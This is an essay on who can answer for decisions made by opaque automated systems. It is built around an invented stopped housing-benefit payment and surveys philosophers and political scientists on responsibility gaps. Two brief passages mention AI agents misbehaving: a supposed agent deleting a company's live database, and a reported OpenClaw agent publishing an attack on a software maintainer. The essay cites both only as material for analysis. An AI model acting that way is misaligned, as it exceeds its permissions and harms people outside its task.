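# Answerability in technological societies: who can answer for what opaque automated systems do

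## What it means to answer for something

One person is answerable to another when the second is entitled to ask why something happened and the first owes them reasons. A surgeon is answerable to her patients in this way, and a minister to parliament. Public agencies, banks, hospitals and employers now leave many decisions to automated systems, and the people in charge of such a system may not understand how it reached a particular outcome. The risk is that this becomes normal throughout society, and nobody can give people the reasons they are owed.

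Joseph Weizenbaum raised a version of the worry that nobody can answer for what opaque systems do in 1976, writing about large computer programs. Andreas Matthias gave it its best-known philosophical form in 2004, writing about machines that learn. Philosophers, lawyers and political scientists have since disagreed about whether answerability is missing at all, who causes the gap, and whether a machine could one day answer for itself. Some of this disagreement is only verbal. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, Lechterman (2021) complains that hardly any two writers on AI mean the same thing by "accountability", and that they talk past each other because they rarely acknowledge the difference. This section therefore starts by defining a few terms, using an invented case.

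### The stopped payment

Suppose a public agency pays a woman a monthly housing benefit. The agency has bought software that compares claimants' records with tax and bank data, gives each claim a risk score, and stops payment on any claim that scores above a threshold. One month her money does not arrive. She telephones the agency and asks why. Here are five replies she might get:

- "The benefit ends when earnings pass 1,400 a month, because it exists for people who cannot otherwise pay their rent. Your employer reported 1,650 for March. If that figure is wrong, send us the payslip."
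- "Your score went up because of a change of address, a second bank account and an irregular income."
- "The system is accurate. Of every hundred payments it stops, it is right about ninety-seven."
- "The system decided."
- Silence: a recorded message, or a form that nobody acknowledges.

Only the reply that gives the rule and its grounds answers her as it stands. She may not like it, but she can challenge it by saying that her employer made a mistake, that the March figure included back pay, or that 1,400 is a cruel place to draw the line.

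The list of factors shows her what affected the score, but not why a change of address should count against anyone's rent money. An official could turn the list into an answer by giving her grounds she could dispute and taking responsibility for them. For example, the official might explain that some people who move go on drawing benefit for the old flat, and that the agency thinks it fair to hold the money while it checks.

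The claim about accuracy supports the decision to buy the software and rely on it, and the agency's director might properly offer it to a parliamentary committee that asked about the purchase. But the claimant asked about the decision to stop her own payment, and she cannot tell from the accuracy figure whether hers is one of the three in every hundred stops that are mistakes.

If a woman asks why her payments stopped and is told "the system decided", she learns what stopped them but not who chose the system, set its threshold or let the result stand. The answer tells her no more about the reasons for the decision than silence would have.

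### Reasons that explain and reasons that justify

The philosopher Angela Smith gives the account of answerability that best fits this case in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012). On her view, a person is morally responsible for something if she is open, in principle, to demands that she justify it. Such a demand has to make sense, and it makes no sense to demand that someone justify her height. "Why are you so short?" could at most be a request for an explanation, which a doctor might supply, and never for a justification.

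The stopped payment shows that explaining a decision and justifying it are different things. Suppose the agency sends the claimant a complete log of every calculation the software performed on her file. The log would fully explain what caused the decision, but it would not show whether anyone had good grounds for it. Now suppose the score rose because of her address, and an official who opens the file afterwards finds that her earnings were over the limit. He can justify keeping the payment stopped, but he has not explained why it stopped, and it would be false to tell her that her earnings were the reason. A full answer therefore needs both grounds that could justify the decision and some assurance that those grounds helped produce it.

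People are not reliable about their own reasons either. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people's justifications for their moral attitudes are often rationalisations constructed afterwards. Smith replies that a quick, unreflective reaction can still embody a judgement about what counts in favour of what, though she admits that no experiment has yet settled the matter. So it would be unfair to compare a machine with an official who always knows his own reasons. But an official does have commitments that others can hold him to once he has stated them.

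Smith argues that a demand for justification makes sense when it concerns something that reflects a person's evaluative judgements, that is, their view of which considerations matter and how much. People are therefore answerable for their deliberate choices, most of their attitudes and many of their unintentional omissions. A manager who never thought to test the software on people with irregular incomes can be answerable for that, if the omission reflects what she thought worth checking.

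Nobody at the agency formed a view about this particular claimant. The director judged that the software was good enough to stop payments before anyone had looked at them, and she can defend that judgement. Much of the dispute about automated systems begins with whether defending it counts as answering for the stop to this claimant's payments.

*Answerability without reasons* dissents from this whole approach. It holds that when people treat one another as answerable, they are fundamentally concerned with practical standards, and an agent's reasons are secondary. On that view, the claimant is asking whether the agency did the job as a competent agency should. The difference matters little here, because the reply that gives the rule and its grounds supplies both a standard and a reason, while the other four supply neither for her case.

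### Owing an answer and having one

Smith says "in principle" because there may be nobody in a position to make the demand. Her condition concerns whether the question would make sense. Answerability for automated decisions also requires somebody with standing to ask and somebody who owes the reply. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) define answerability to include one party's capacity and willingness to reveal the reasons behind a decision and the other party's entitlement to request them.

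Their definition combines owing an answer with having one, and the two are better kept apart. An official on the telephone who says "the system decided" may be just as answerable as one who can cite the rule, even though he cannot give the answer he owes. If being unable to answer removed the obligation, an agency could avoid answering to its claimants by making sure that its staff knew nothing. From here on, "answerable" means owing an answer, whether or not one can give it. A society loses answerability when the people who owe answers can no longer give them, or when nobody can find those people.

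Loi and Spielkamp also describe a case in which a sincere answer is not enough. A public servant who recruits staff uses software that rates applicants' CVs. Her managers encourage it, she is short of time, and nobody has trained her properly. When a rejected candidate asks for her reasons, she truthfully replies that, as far as she could tell, relying on the rating was the best way to rank people fairly. But the software was unsuited to that post, and she had no way of knowing. Loi and Spielkamp think that no reasonable person should find her reply satisfactory. They add that blaming or punishing her would not achieve accountability either.

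### Blame, liability and accountability

Blameworthiness means being a fitting target of blame, and it requires more than answerability. Smith states that whether someone deserves criticism also depends on whether what she did violated a moral norm, so a person who answers well may be blameless. Maximilian Kiener (2023) describes answerability as concerning when a person should explain, justify or excuse conduct to others. Including excuses is helpful because an answer need not justify the conduct. "We confused you with another woman of the same name, and we are sorry" does not justify the mistake, but it answers the claimant better than most justifications would.

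Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, take the separation further. They imagine the head of a research group who lets an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human involvement) manage her correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Suppose it forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, and she neither foresaw nor controlled that message. They hold that she is answerable regardless of fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions beforehand. This claim is stronger than Smith's, and a reader who ties answerability to a person's own judgements may resist it. But the two views are closer than they look, because deciding to hand over one's correspondence is itself a judgement that one can defend or fail to defend.

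Liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment, and it can fall on someone who has no explanation to give. Da Silva (2024), in *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, distinguishes holding a person morally responsible from merely placing her under a legal obligation. He also discusses the philosopher Christian List's proposal to require somebody to accept strict liability (liability without proof of fault) before an AI system may go on the market. Under such a rule, the claimant might receive her arrears and compensation without learning why the payment stopped.

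Philosophers and political scientists use the term "accountability" differently. David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) distinguishes the three conceptions of moral responsibility named in its title. His later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, connects attributability with a person's character, answerability with her judgement, and accountability with her regard for other people. For Shoemaker, a person is answerable when she is open to assessment of the reasons she takes to justify her actions, and accountable when she is open to sanction for flouting the demands that define a relationship.

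Shoemaker illustrates the difference with two stories about a married couple. In one, George gives Martha carnations every anniversary, although she has hinted strongly that she dislikes them, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, he has had several affairs, and she attacks him with a golf club. Shoemaker sees two kinds of responsibility here, but Smith sees only one, with failures of very different seriousness. She objects that, on Shoemaker's view, if Martha finally lost her temper over the carnations, George would go from being answerable to being accountable even though nothing about him had changed. The objection is a good one, but both philosophers leave room for a demand for reasons that comes before any punishment, which is all the stopped payment example requires.

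### Bovens's actor and forum

Scholars of government use "accountability" in a more institutional sense, the one that matters most for public agencies. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor, who is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, and a forum, the person or body entitled to demand that account. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens breaks this definition into seven parts, all of which must be present.

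| Part of the definition | In the stopped-payment case |
| --- | --- |
| A relationship between an actor and a forum | The agency (or one of its officials) and a benefits tribunal |
| An obligation on the actor | The law compels the agency to reply |
| To explain and justify | The agency gives grounds for the stop; a press release would not do |
| The actor's conduct | Buying the software, choosing the threshold, letting the stop stand |
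| The forum can pose questions | The tribunal asks why a change of address should count |
| The forum can pass judgement | The tribunal finds the stop lawful or unlawful |
| The actor may face consequences | The agency has to repay her, or the minister loses face |

Answerability covers the middle of this table, explaining and questioning. Adding judgement and consequences makes it accountability. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but can still be very effective at getting redress. For him, consequences need only be possible, but an actor who could never face any, whatever they said, is only passing on information.

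Transparency, consultation and control are not the same as accountability, though people commonly call them that. An agency might publish the source code of its software without any particular body ever scrutinising it. Consulting claimants before the purchase doesn't qualify either, because accountability concerns what an actor has already done. Control is a broader notion, since a ministry that can give the agency orders controls it whether or not anyone explains anything.

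Bovens counts at least five types of forum (political, legal, administrative, professional and social), which apply different criteria to the same conduct. An organisation may therefore satisfy one and ignore another. Lechterman cites Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, who judged the World Bank remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. The benefits agency could easily be in the same position. It may send the ministry detailed quarterly reports on money saved and fraud detected, yet have no procedure for telling one woman why her rent money stopped.

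### A relation, not a feature of the software

Calls for "accountable AI" often treat accountability as a quality that a system has more or less of, like speed. The definitions above do not allow this. The philosopher Gary Watson described responsibility as a relation with three places, in a remark that *Holding others responsible* takes up: someone is responsible, to others, for something. The software at the agency fills none of the three. It is neither the person who owes the reply nor the person who may ask for it, and what the reply concerns is the conduct of those who use it. (Whether a machine could ever fill the first place is a separate question.)

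Two agencies can install the same program with the same threshold and still differ in whether a claimant can get an answer. In one, a named official must reply to every claimant within two weeks, has access to the file, and can restart the payment. The other has a recorded message. Whether an answer is useful also depends on who asks. A list of weighted factors might satisfy an engineer looking for a bug but be useless to the claimant. Loi and Spielkamp make the related point that how explainable a system is depends on the cognitive abilities of the person using it.

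The software still matters, because an official cannot pass on reasons that he has no way of finding out, and some systems make those reasons much harder to find than others.

### Three kinds of opacity

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it works. In *How the machine thinks* (2016), a study of the algorithms used for tasks such as spam filtering, fraud detection and credit scoring, Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity.

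Some systems are opaque because a company or state deliberately keeps their workings secret. If the firm that sold an agency its software treats the scoring formula as a trade secret, somebody knows why a claimant's score rose but will not say. A court could order the firm to disclose the formula.

Another source of opacity is technical illiteracy. The formula may be open to anyone who can read code, but neither the official on the telephone nor the claimant can. The agency could train its staff or hire an expert to explain the code.

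The last arises from machine learning itself, in which a program derives its own rules from large amounts of data, and from the scale at which such programs must run to be useful. If the software has fitted many thousands of numerical weights to past cases, its engineers can inspect every weight but may still be unable to explain why one claim scored higher than the next in terms that a person could consider as a reason. Disclosure and training do not help much, because people with full access and expertise face the same difficulty.

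The distinction matters for answerability because with secrecy and illiteracy, some people have an answer but withhold it or cannot convey it, whereas with the opacity of machine learning, there may be nobody who has one. The first two kinds matter too. Loi and Spielkamp doubt that black-box models (those whose rules even their programmers cannot state) are the only reason to worry about accountability, and the recruiter in their example could have gone wrong with a very simple scoring formula.

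### Rule by nobody and the problem of many hands

People failed to get answers from large organisations long before automation. Hannah Arendt, in *On Violence* (1970), described bureaucracy as rule by nobody, a system of offices in which no one, neither one ruler nor many, is responsible for what happens. She argued that if tyranny is government that does not have to account for itself, then rule by nobody is the most tyrannical kind, because no one is left to ask. A tyrant's subjects at least know who is responsible.

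Ten years later the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave a less sweeping diagnosis, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to identify anyone as morally responsible for the result. Bovens describes how decisions cross many desks and pass through committees, whose members inherit practices, add their own, and leave before the effects show. What an organisation does is then often the product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Behind the stopped payment there might be a minister who wanted savings, a procurement team that compared three bids, a firm that built the model on old case files, a manager who set the threshold, and a caseworker who was told to leave the system's decisions alone.

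Bovens lists four ways a forum can respond. It can hold the organisation to account, as courts often do. It can call on the person at the top to answer for everyone below. It can pick any member and make him answer for the whole, which Bovens thinks fair only in special circumstances, such as a small cabinet. Or it can judge each individual by his own contribution, which Bovens considers the most morally adequate.

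Some of these approaches are more useful than others to someone who wants reasons. Suing the agency as a body spares the claimant the work of finding out who did what, but she needs somebody to do that work. The minister can apologise and resign without ever having heard of the threshold. Tracing individual contributions is slow and expensive, but it is the most likely to uncover reasons that someone actually had.

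Da Silva distinguishes the problem of many hands from a responsibility gap, in which responsibility for a harm seems called for although no one meets the conditions for bearing it, but he allows that some cases are both. In one of his examples, a ship sinks after routine but sloppy maintenance while following an approved but riskier route, and on standard theories no individual or combination of individuals is fully responsible for the deaths. An inquiry into such a sinking can still collect the reasons of the person who approved the route and of whoever skimped on the maintenance. In the case of the stopped payment, an inquiry could get candid replies from the minister, the procurement team, the firm, the manager and the caseworker, and still not learn why a change of address should have cost this claimant her rent.

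## The case that opaque automation leaves no one able to answer

Some writers think that inquiries like the one into the stopped payment will usually end without reasons once opaque systems make the decisions. The strongest version of their argument combines points that Weizenbaum, Matthias and others made separately:

1. When an opaque automated system settles someone's case, an answer can come from only three places: the grounds on which the system settled it, the reasons of the people who built, bought and ran the system, or the system itself.
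2. Nobody can recover those grounds in a form that the person affected could weigh as reasons.
3. The people behind the system could neither foresee nor control this particular outcome, so their reasons for using the system do not extend to it.
4. The system cannot answer for itself.
5. Organisations come to depend on such systems and can neither withdraw nor rewrite them.

If all five are true, organisations will go on owing people reasons that nobody can give.

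Most opponents attack the premise about foresight and control. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) describes several of these opponents. Peter Königs calls the gap a "philosophical mirage" because he thinks the harms come from reckless or malicious developers and users. Johannes Himmelreich and Lars Moen think that if we describe the cases properly, we can nearly always find particular people who had enough control to be fully responsible. Daniel Tigard objects to inferring that no one can answer from the fact that no one had control, since somebody may still be able to give reasons even where nobody is to blame.

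The other premises have opponents too. Philip Pettit holds that a corporation can be responsible in its own right, which would make it a fourth candidate to answer for what a system does. People who favour legal personhood for AI systems hope the system itself could bear responsibility. On whether anyone can recover the grounds, *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) cites Joshua Kroll's argument that inscrutable software is a solvable technical problem that persists because of who holds power. Robert Sparrow accepts that autonomous weapons would leave a responsibility gap, but he does not accept that armies must have them and wants them banned. John Danaher accepts even the conclusion, and thinks that when every option is terrible it can be better to let a machine choose, although nobody is then responsible for the choice.

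### Programs that nobody understands

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published the core of this argument in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), four years before his best-known book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. The paper contrasts two ways of building a program. Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics, rested on explicit theories, so a user who thought a result was wrong was (programming errors aside) disagreeing with a particular piece of mathematics and could argue about it. But governments and armies also relied on what he calls "enormous patchworks of programming techniques", and he mentions the systems that selected targets in Vietnam. Teams of programmers had worked on such systems for years. By the time anyone used the systems, most of the programmers had left, and no person or small group understood how the systems worked.

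He concludes that decisions come to depend on rules and criteria that no one knows explicitly, and that these rules become immune to change because anyone who alters a system without understanding it will probably break it.

Suppose the benefit agency's software were a patchwork of this sort. Years ago a contractor, since retired, added a rule about changes of address to catch one kind of fraud. The official on the telephone cannot tell the claimant what the rule is for, because nobody at the agency knows. Nobody dares delete it, because that might stop every payment in the country.

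To explain why this matters, Weizenbaum recalls that his father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written". Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine its author, work out what that author valued, and disagree. He could not do this with the Pentagon's systems, which in his view had no real authors.

He also quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who conceded that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only long after it has done its work, when criticism is no longer any use. This makes the argument easier to defend, because its defenders need not claim that the grounds for a decision are lost for ever. If an engineer needs eighteen months to reconstruct why a system stopped a payment, the explanation will come too late to help a woman whose rent is due on Friday.

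Weizenbaum's evidence is weak. He does not examine any of the military systems he mentions, or describe anyone who asked for an answer and failed to get one. He also overstates his conclusion. He writes that policy makers have abdicated their decisions to a technology they do not understand, and that responsibility has "altogether evaporated". But abdicating is itself an act, and people can ask the policy makers why they did it. The end of the article supports this reading, because he tells computer scientists that they can and must decide what to build, and that calling such systems inevitable amounts to surrendering one's humanity.

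Claims about dependence need similar care. In a passage from his 1976 book that Nicholas Carr quotes on Edge, Weizenbaum says that a computer becomes indispensable once nobody can remove it "without fatally impairing the whole structure", and adds that this is virtually a tautology. Because he is right about that, the statement can't be used to determine whether any particular agency has reached that point. People who do depend on a system they cannot understand have little choice but to trust it. That connection is the thesis of *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980), a report written at MIT under Weizenbaum's supervision.

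Weizenbaum also expected systems that no one understood to be hard to change, but machine learning separates the two problems. A learned model is harder to understand than the patchwork programs he described but easier to change, because an agency can retrain it on new data without knowing the criteria of either the old version or the new one. If an agency does get stuck, its staffing is the more likely cause. An agency that has dismissed the caseworkers who used to decide claims can replace one model with another, but it cannot quickly return to having people decide.

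### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wrote about accountability in the industry that makes computer programs. She held that people are accountable when they step forward to answer for harm they are to blame for. She feared that they would do so less and less in a computerised society, sometimes because they were honestly unsure who was at fault and sometimes because they preferred to avoid the question. She named four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Moss, Nissenbaum and colleagues, restates these barriers and updates them for machine learning.

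One barrier is the problem of many hands. In a software company, nobody makes all the decisions. Separate groups write separate parts of a program, the program relies on software written by other people, and a fault may lie in the hardware. Machine learning adds more people, because one team may frame the task, another may choose the data, and others may train candidate models, pick the best and monitor it in use. Many developers also start from a model that a large company has already trained, and many people contributed to that model too.

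Nissenbaum's second barrier is the habit of treating bugs as a natural hazard that is nobody's fault. This may have been a transparent excuse in 1996, but it is more plausible now because any statistical model makes some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector that is 94 per cent accurate. If it misses a tumour, its engineers can say that it is performing as they promised, and if its accuracy drops, they can call that a bug. The benefit agency uses the same excuse when it tells the claimant that ninety-seven stops in a hundred are correct. Somebody decided that three wrongful stops in a hundred were acceptable, and citing the percentage makes that decision look like a property of the software.

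People also use the computer as a scapegoat when they say "the system decided." Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Cooper and colleagues add that companies sometimes blame the user instead, as has happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Software firms insist on their property rights but use their licences to disclaim any liability for what the product does. The firm that sold the agency its software might refuse to show an auditor the formula because it is a trade secret, and point to a contract in which the agency accepted all the risk.

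Each barrier makes the claimant less likely to get an answer, but none makes an answer impossible. Cooper and colleagues say that the barriers come from how people produce software and install it in institutions, and are not necessarily essential to software. They think that tracing a harm through pre-trained components is a technical problem that engineers can address. As evidence that barriers can weaken, they cite research on algorithmic fairness. Computer scientists came to expect one another to correct discriminatory results, and developed methods for doing so, when they could have dismissed those results as bugs or as an unavoidable feature of statistics. This shows that a profession can stop accepting an excuse, but a researcher who designs a fairer algorithm has not answered to the people who were turned down under the unfair one.

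### Matthias and machines that learn

We ordinarily hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that this is fair only if that person knew, or could have known, how the machine would behave (the knowledge condition) and could have made it behave differently (the control condition). But some machines learn, and change their own rules while in use. Matthias argues that nobody may meet either condition for what such a machine does, even when nobody has behaved badly, and that it would then be unfair to hold the maker or operator responsible. In words that Da Silva quotes, he calls "traditional ways of responsibility ascription" incompatible with "our sense of justice".

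On this argument, each member of staff involved in the stopped payment lacked knowledge or control, and some lacked both. The manager who set the threshold knew roughly how many payments the software would stop each month, but not that a new address would count against this woman. The engineers chose the training data and the learning method, and the program used these to work out how much weight to give addresses. The caseworker could see the score but had instructions not to change it.

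Da Silva discusses Himmelreich's test for whether such a case is a genuine gap or just bad luck. A case passes if something with at least minimal agency produced the outcome, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A flood that destroys a house fails because a flood is not even a minimal agent. The stopped payment may well pass. If a caseworker had stopped a woman's rent money because she had moved house, we would expect the caseworker to explain herself.

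AI agents seem to strengthen the argument. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, point out that such systems act faster than people can intervene, which leaves even an attentive operator with little control. But they also complain that the word "autonomous" hides human decisions. When an agent deletes a company's live database, it does so after people have defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment. A defender of Matthias can accept this and reply that none of these people decided to delete the database. The dispute is then about how far their earlier decisions make them answerable for the deletion.

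Matthias describes a system that learns to recognise lung cancer in microscope images of biopsies. Its designers took great care that it would hardly ever miss a cancer, but much less care to avoid false alarms, which can cause financial, practical and emotional harm. If a patient who had a false alarm asked them why, they could reasonably answer that a missed cancer is usually worse. But they could not tell her what about her cells led the system to classify them as cancerous.

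The knowledge condition is also easier to meet than Matthias suggests when a model stops learning before anyone uses it. The benefit agency could run such a model on last year's claims and see which payments it would have stopped. The agency would not know why, but it would know what to expect. If the test showed that people who had recently moved would lose their payments, the agency could ask whether that was right. An agency that skipped this test cannot claim that nobody could have known. Matthias's argument is strongest for systems that keep learning after the people in charge have finished testing them.

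Knowledge and control are conditions for blame, but a blameless official may still owe the claimant a reply. Matthias therefore does not establish on his own that no one is answerable. He gives a reason to think that people's reasons for buying the software, or for setting the threshold where they did, do not explain the decision in an individual case. The argument also needs Weizenbaum, who gives a reason to think that the grounds for that decision are missing as well.

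### Whether this is only many hands again

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, objects that the responsibility gap reduces to one of two old problems, depending on what kind of agency we first attribute to AI. It is the problem of many hands if we hold only individuals responsible. Otherwise, we have to accept that collectives can be responsible agents, and the question becomes the one philosophers already ask about companies and states. He thinks gaps involving AI do have some features of their own, but complains that AI ethics has had trouble identifying them.

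A case with only one person behind the system can test whether the problem reduces to one of many hands. A landlady might collect records of her own past tenants, train a model on them herself, and let it turn down applicants. If one of them asks why, she clearly owes the reply, because nobody else was involved. But if the model is complicated enough, she may be no more able than the benefit agency to explain why an applicant scored badly.

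Many people contributed to the sinking of the ship in the earlier example, yet an inquiry could collect each person's reasons. Da Silva also notes that a responsibility gap can arise even from the votes of a committee of three.

Llorca Albareda could reply that the landlady probably downloaded a model that a company had trained, so many hands were involved after all. This is often true. But she could question everyone at that company and still be unable to tell the applicant why he scored badly, because the engineers don't know the reasons either, even collectively.

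The other half of his claim helps the claimant more. If the agency is a responsible agent in its own right, we know who owes her an answer and who should repay her arrears, even if no employee is at fault. But we still do not know what the answer is. The agency can learn its reasons only from its staff and records, and if the staff do not know them and the records do not show them, calling the agency an agent will not help. So the reduction may succeed for blame, where the difficulty is finding somebody who deserves enough of it, but fail for reasons.

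### Unaccountable whatever the effort

Nguyen and colleagues go further than Matthias. They claim that under some arrangements people cannot achieve accountability however hard they try, and they call this "constitutive" unaccountability. The idea comes from the philosopher John Searle's work on institutions. Knowing how to run a company does not make someone a company director, because that position exists only under rules that create it and confer it on somebody. They think being accountable is a similar position, which institutions confer on those they expect to justify their conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences. In some arrangements of people, software and institutions, nobody holds that position. On their view, accountability is then absent from the arrangement, rather than merely obstructed by it.

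They looked for such arrangements in three stages. A database search for papers on AI or algorithms that used words like "unaccountable" returned 472 results, and after screening these and following up citations they kept 15 papers. They then reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals, 13 of them technical, 7 legal and 7 concerned with AI's social side. From this material they derived nine categories of unaccountability, divided into 20 themes:

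- Structural: responsibility spreads across people and organisations; nobody can punish the actor in question; the law is unclear or practitioners do not know the standards.
- Technological: nobody can understand or trace what the system does; it acts too fast or changes too much for oversight to keep up; the system lacks the capacities that moral responsibility requires.
- Normative: people shift blame or defer to the machine; they describe AI as inevitable or beyond control; they put profit first.

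They also found eight links between categories. For example, commercial secrecy makes systems more opaque, and opacity makes them harder to supervise as they run. These links add to Nissenbaum's list, whose barriers earlier writers had mostly studied one at a time. If the links are real, when an agency removes one obstacle, another may soon restore it.

The evidence for the links is thin, though. The team kept a link if at least three passages in the papers or interviews described one condition as producing, enabling or reinforcing another. The links therefore reflect what authors and professionals believe, and nobody in the study observed one condition affecting another. One team member coded all 27 transcripts and the others reviewed the codes in meetings, but they did not measure agreement between coders because their categories were still changing. They chose the interviewees deliberately,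 through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and had originally interviewed them for a broader project. A sample like this can reveal problems that the literature has missed, such as practitioners being unaware of accountability standards or out of touch with them, which came up in 20 interview passages but in none of the 15 papers. But it cannot show how common any condition is, let alone that effort could not overcome it.

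In the third stage, the researchers turned their themes into 20 questions, each about one condition, and used public documents to answer them for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision. One OpenClaw agent had published an attack on a software maintainer. The researchers detected 17 of the 20 conditions. The project had hundreds of contributors but no designated owner, its licence disclaimed all liability, and nobody could shut down every copy. They found no sign of the other three conditions: people deferring uncritically to the system, claims that it was too complex to govern, and commercial pressure.

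It is hard to say whether seventeen is a lot, because there is nothing to compare it with. Nguyen and colleagues applied the questions to one system, and they say that its exceptional autonomy may partly explain the result. Any AI system now in use would also get the same answer to some of the questions, such as whether it has the characteristics of a natural person and whether it can understand, experience or learn from consequences. A closely supervised hospital program would fail both, even if a named doctor answered for everything it did.

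The phrase "regardless of effort" also suggests a stronger claim than the study makes. It refers to effort within an existing arrangement, and the study allows that changing the arrangement can make accountability possible. The study places the conditions on a scale. At one end are those that an organisation can fix with existing measures, such as stating clearly who is responsible for what. Most fall in the middle and would require new rules or changes to liability or incentives, which are possible but may be resisted by those who benefit from the current arrangement. At the far end, accountability is conceptually impossible because every candidate lacks the necessary capacities. The study's example is that an AI system cannot experience punishment or remorse. This rules out holding the machine accountable, but not its owner or deployer. Even here, according to the study, governments can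 make people liable regardless of fault or restrict where the system may be used.

The study supports the claim that effort after the event can fail to produce an answer, but not the stronger claim that no one could ever arrange for somebody to answer. Nguyen and colleagues judged that nobody could reconstruct the chain of causes behind the OpenClaw agent's attack, and noted that its operator had never had to register it. The benefit agency would be in the same position if it retrained its model in April and kept no copy of the old one. No inquiry in June could then establish why the March payment stopped. If the agency had kept the old model and the claimant's file, an engineer could at least rerun her claim with the previous address and see whether the payment would have gone through.

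## The case that there is no gap, or none worth fearing

Many of those who deny that automation leaves a gap argue that someone always decided to rely on the system and can answer for that decision. Similarly, an agency that keeps no copy of its old model has made a choice and can be asked why. Other writers argue that people are as opaque as machines, so a claimant who gets no real reasons from software has lost nothing she used to have. John Danaher, who works on law and ethics at Galway, accepts that automation can leave nobody responsible but thinks we should sometimes welcome this. These arguments do not depend on one another.

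### Choosing to rely on a system

Johannes Himmelreich makes the case with a military commander who sends out an autonomous weapon that kills someone it should not have killed. She had no control over that killing. But as Oimann and Tollon summarise his argument in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, she did control the risk of it, because she could have left the weapon behind. Himmelreich thinks this is enough to hold her responsible fairly. The director of the benefit agency is in much the same position. She did not stop this woman's rent money, but she accepted a risk that the software would wrongly stop some payments, for reasons such as saving money or making fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did.

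This makes the director answerable for running the risk, but neither her reasons nor the accuracy figure explains why the software stopped this claimant's payment. If the software fails in a way nobody foresaw, even her account of the risk will be incomplete, because she never weighed that failure.

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) denies that the grounds are missing and calls the purely opaque system a category error. He argues that people who complain of black boxes look for understanding in the machinery, when they should look at those who designed it and put it to use. Whoever deploys a system has judged it fit for some purpose, and others can demand the grounds for that judgement. They can also study the system without following its calculations, by asking what its makers wanted it to do and which alternatives they rejected, or by comparing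 its inputs with its outputs.

Kroll gives the example of a lender whose model learns that well-dressed borrowers repay their loans more often. Nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, so a lender who checked the model properly would reject it. Kroll concedes that the mechanics of learned models are generally hard to follow. But he thinks a lender who applies one to people without asking what its results stand for has made a choice, "perhaps one born of laziness", and he calls deploying inadequate technology malpractice.

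The change of address looks very similar, and a trial run on last year's claims could have revealed it. Kroll improves here on Weizenbaum and Matthias, who both tend to write as if the technology made ignorance unavoidable. In many cases where nobody can answer for what a system did, someone could have prevented that earlier.

But Kroll wants organisations to disclose the assumptions and choices behind a system, and does not think they need to explain each thing it does. Such disclosure would help a parliamentary committee more than it would help the claimant. He also admits that poorly documented software is remarkably common, so an inquiry may find that the agency judged the system fit because it was persuaded by a sales presentation. An official who gave that reason would have answered for the purchase, though badly.

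Daniel Tigard reaches the same conclusion by another route in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020). Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) sets out the core of Tigard's argument as a dilemma. If we can trace a machine's action back to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then there was never a proper target, so it was a mistake to demand one and there is still no gap.

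Tigard's argument has a problem with untraceable harms by machines, because it requires them to be like the movements of the planets. We don't mind that nobody is responsible for those, because we never expected anyone to be. The stopped payment is different because the agency had a duty to pay this woman and took her money away under a rule that is supposed to have grounds. It makes sense for her to ask for those grounds, even if the agency can find nobody able to give them.

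Besides posing the dilemma, Tigard thinks our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Oimann and Tollon connect this to an old dispute about which comes first, being responsible or being held responsible. Himmelreich thinks that facts about a person, such as what she controlled, determine whether others may hold her responsible. On their reading, Tigard thinks the practice of holding people responsible determines who is responsible. Both conclude that there is no gap, but their reasons do not support each other. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who starts from the practice and still believes in the gap.

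Starting from the practice helps the claimant, because the agency cannot escape her question just by proving that it lacked control. But if people got used to hearing "the system decided" and stopped asking, the practice would have changed, and there might be no gap to complain of. Defenders of this kind of view usually add that our responses have to be fitting, and they would say that giving up is not a fitting response to losing one's rent money. They then have to explain why it is unfitting, which is hard to do without mentioning what the agency knew or could have done.

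### Answerable without fault

Of the writers mentioned so far, Maximilian Kiener has developed the claim that somebody can answer in the most detail. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), he proposes a sufficient condition: a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if she was not at fault.

Kiener's model is a lorry driver, invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who runs over a child through bad luck. Drivers have an obligation to guard against collisions, and this one took every reasonable precaution. Kiener thinks the child's parents may still demand that he acknowledge his part, tell them what care he took, and assure them that he does not take the death lightly. If he dismissed the death as nothing to do with him, he would wrong them again.

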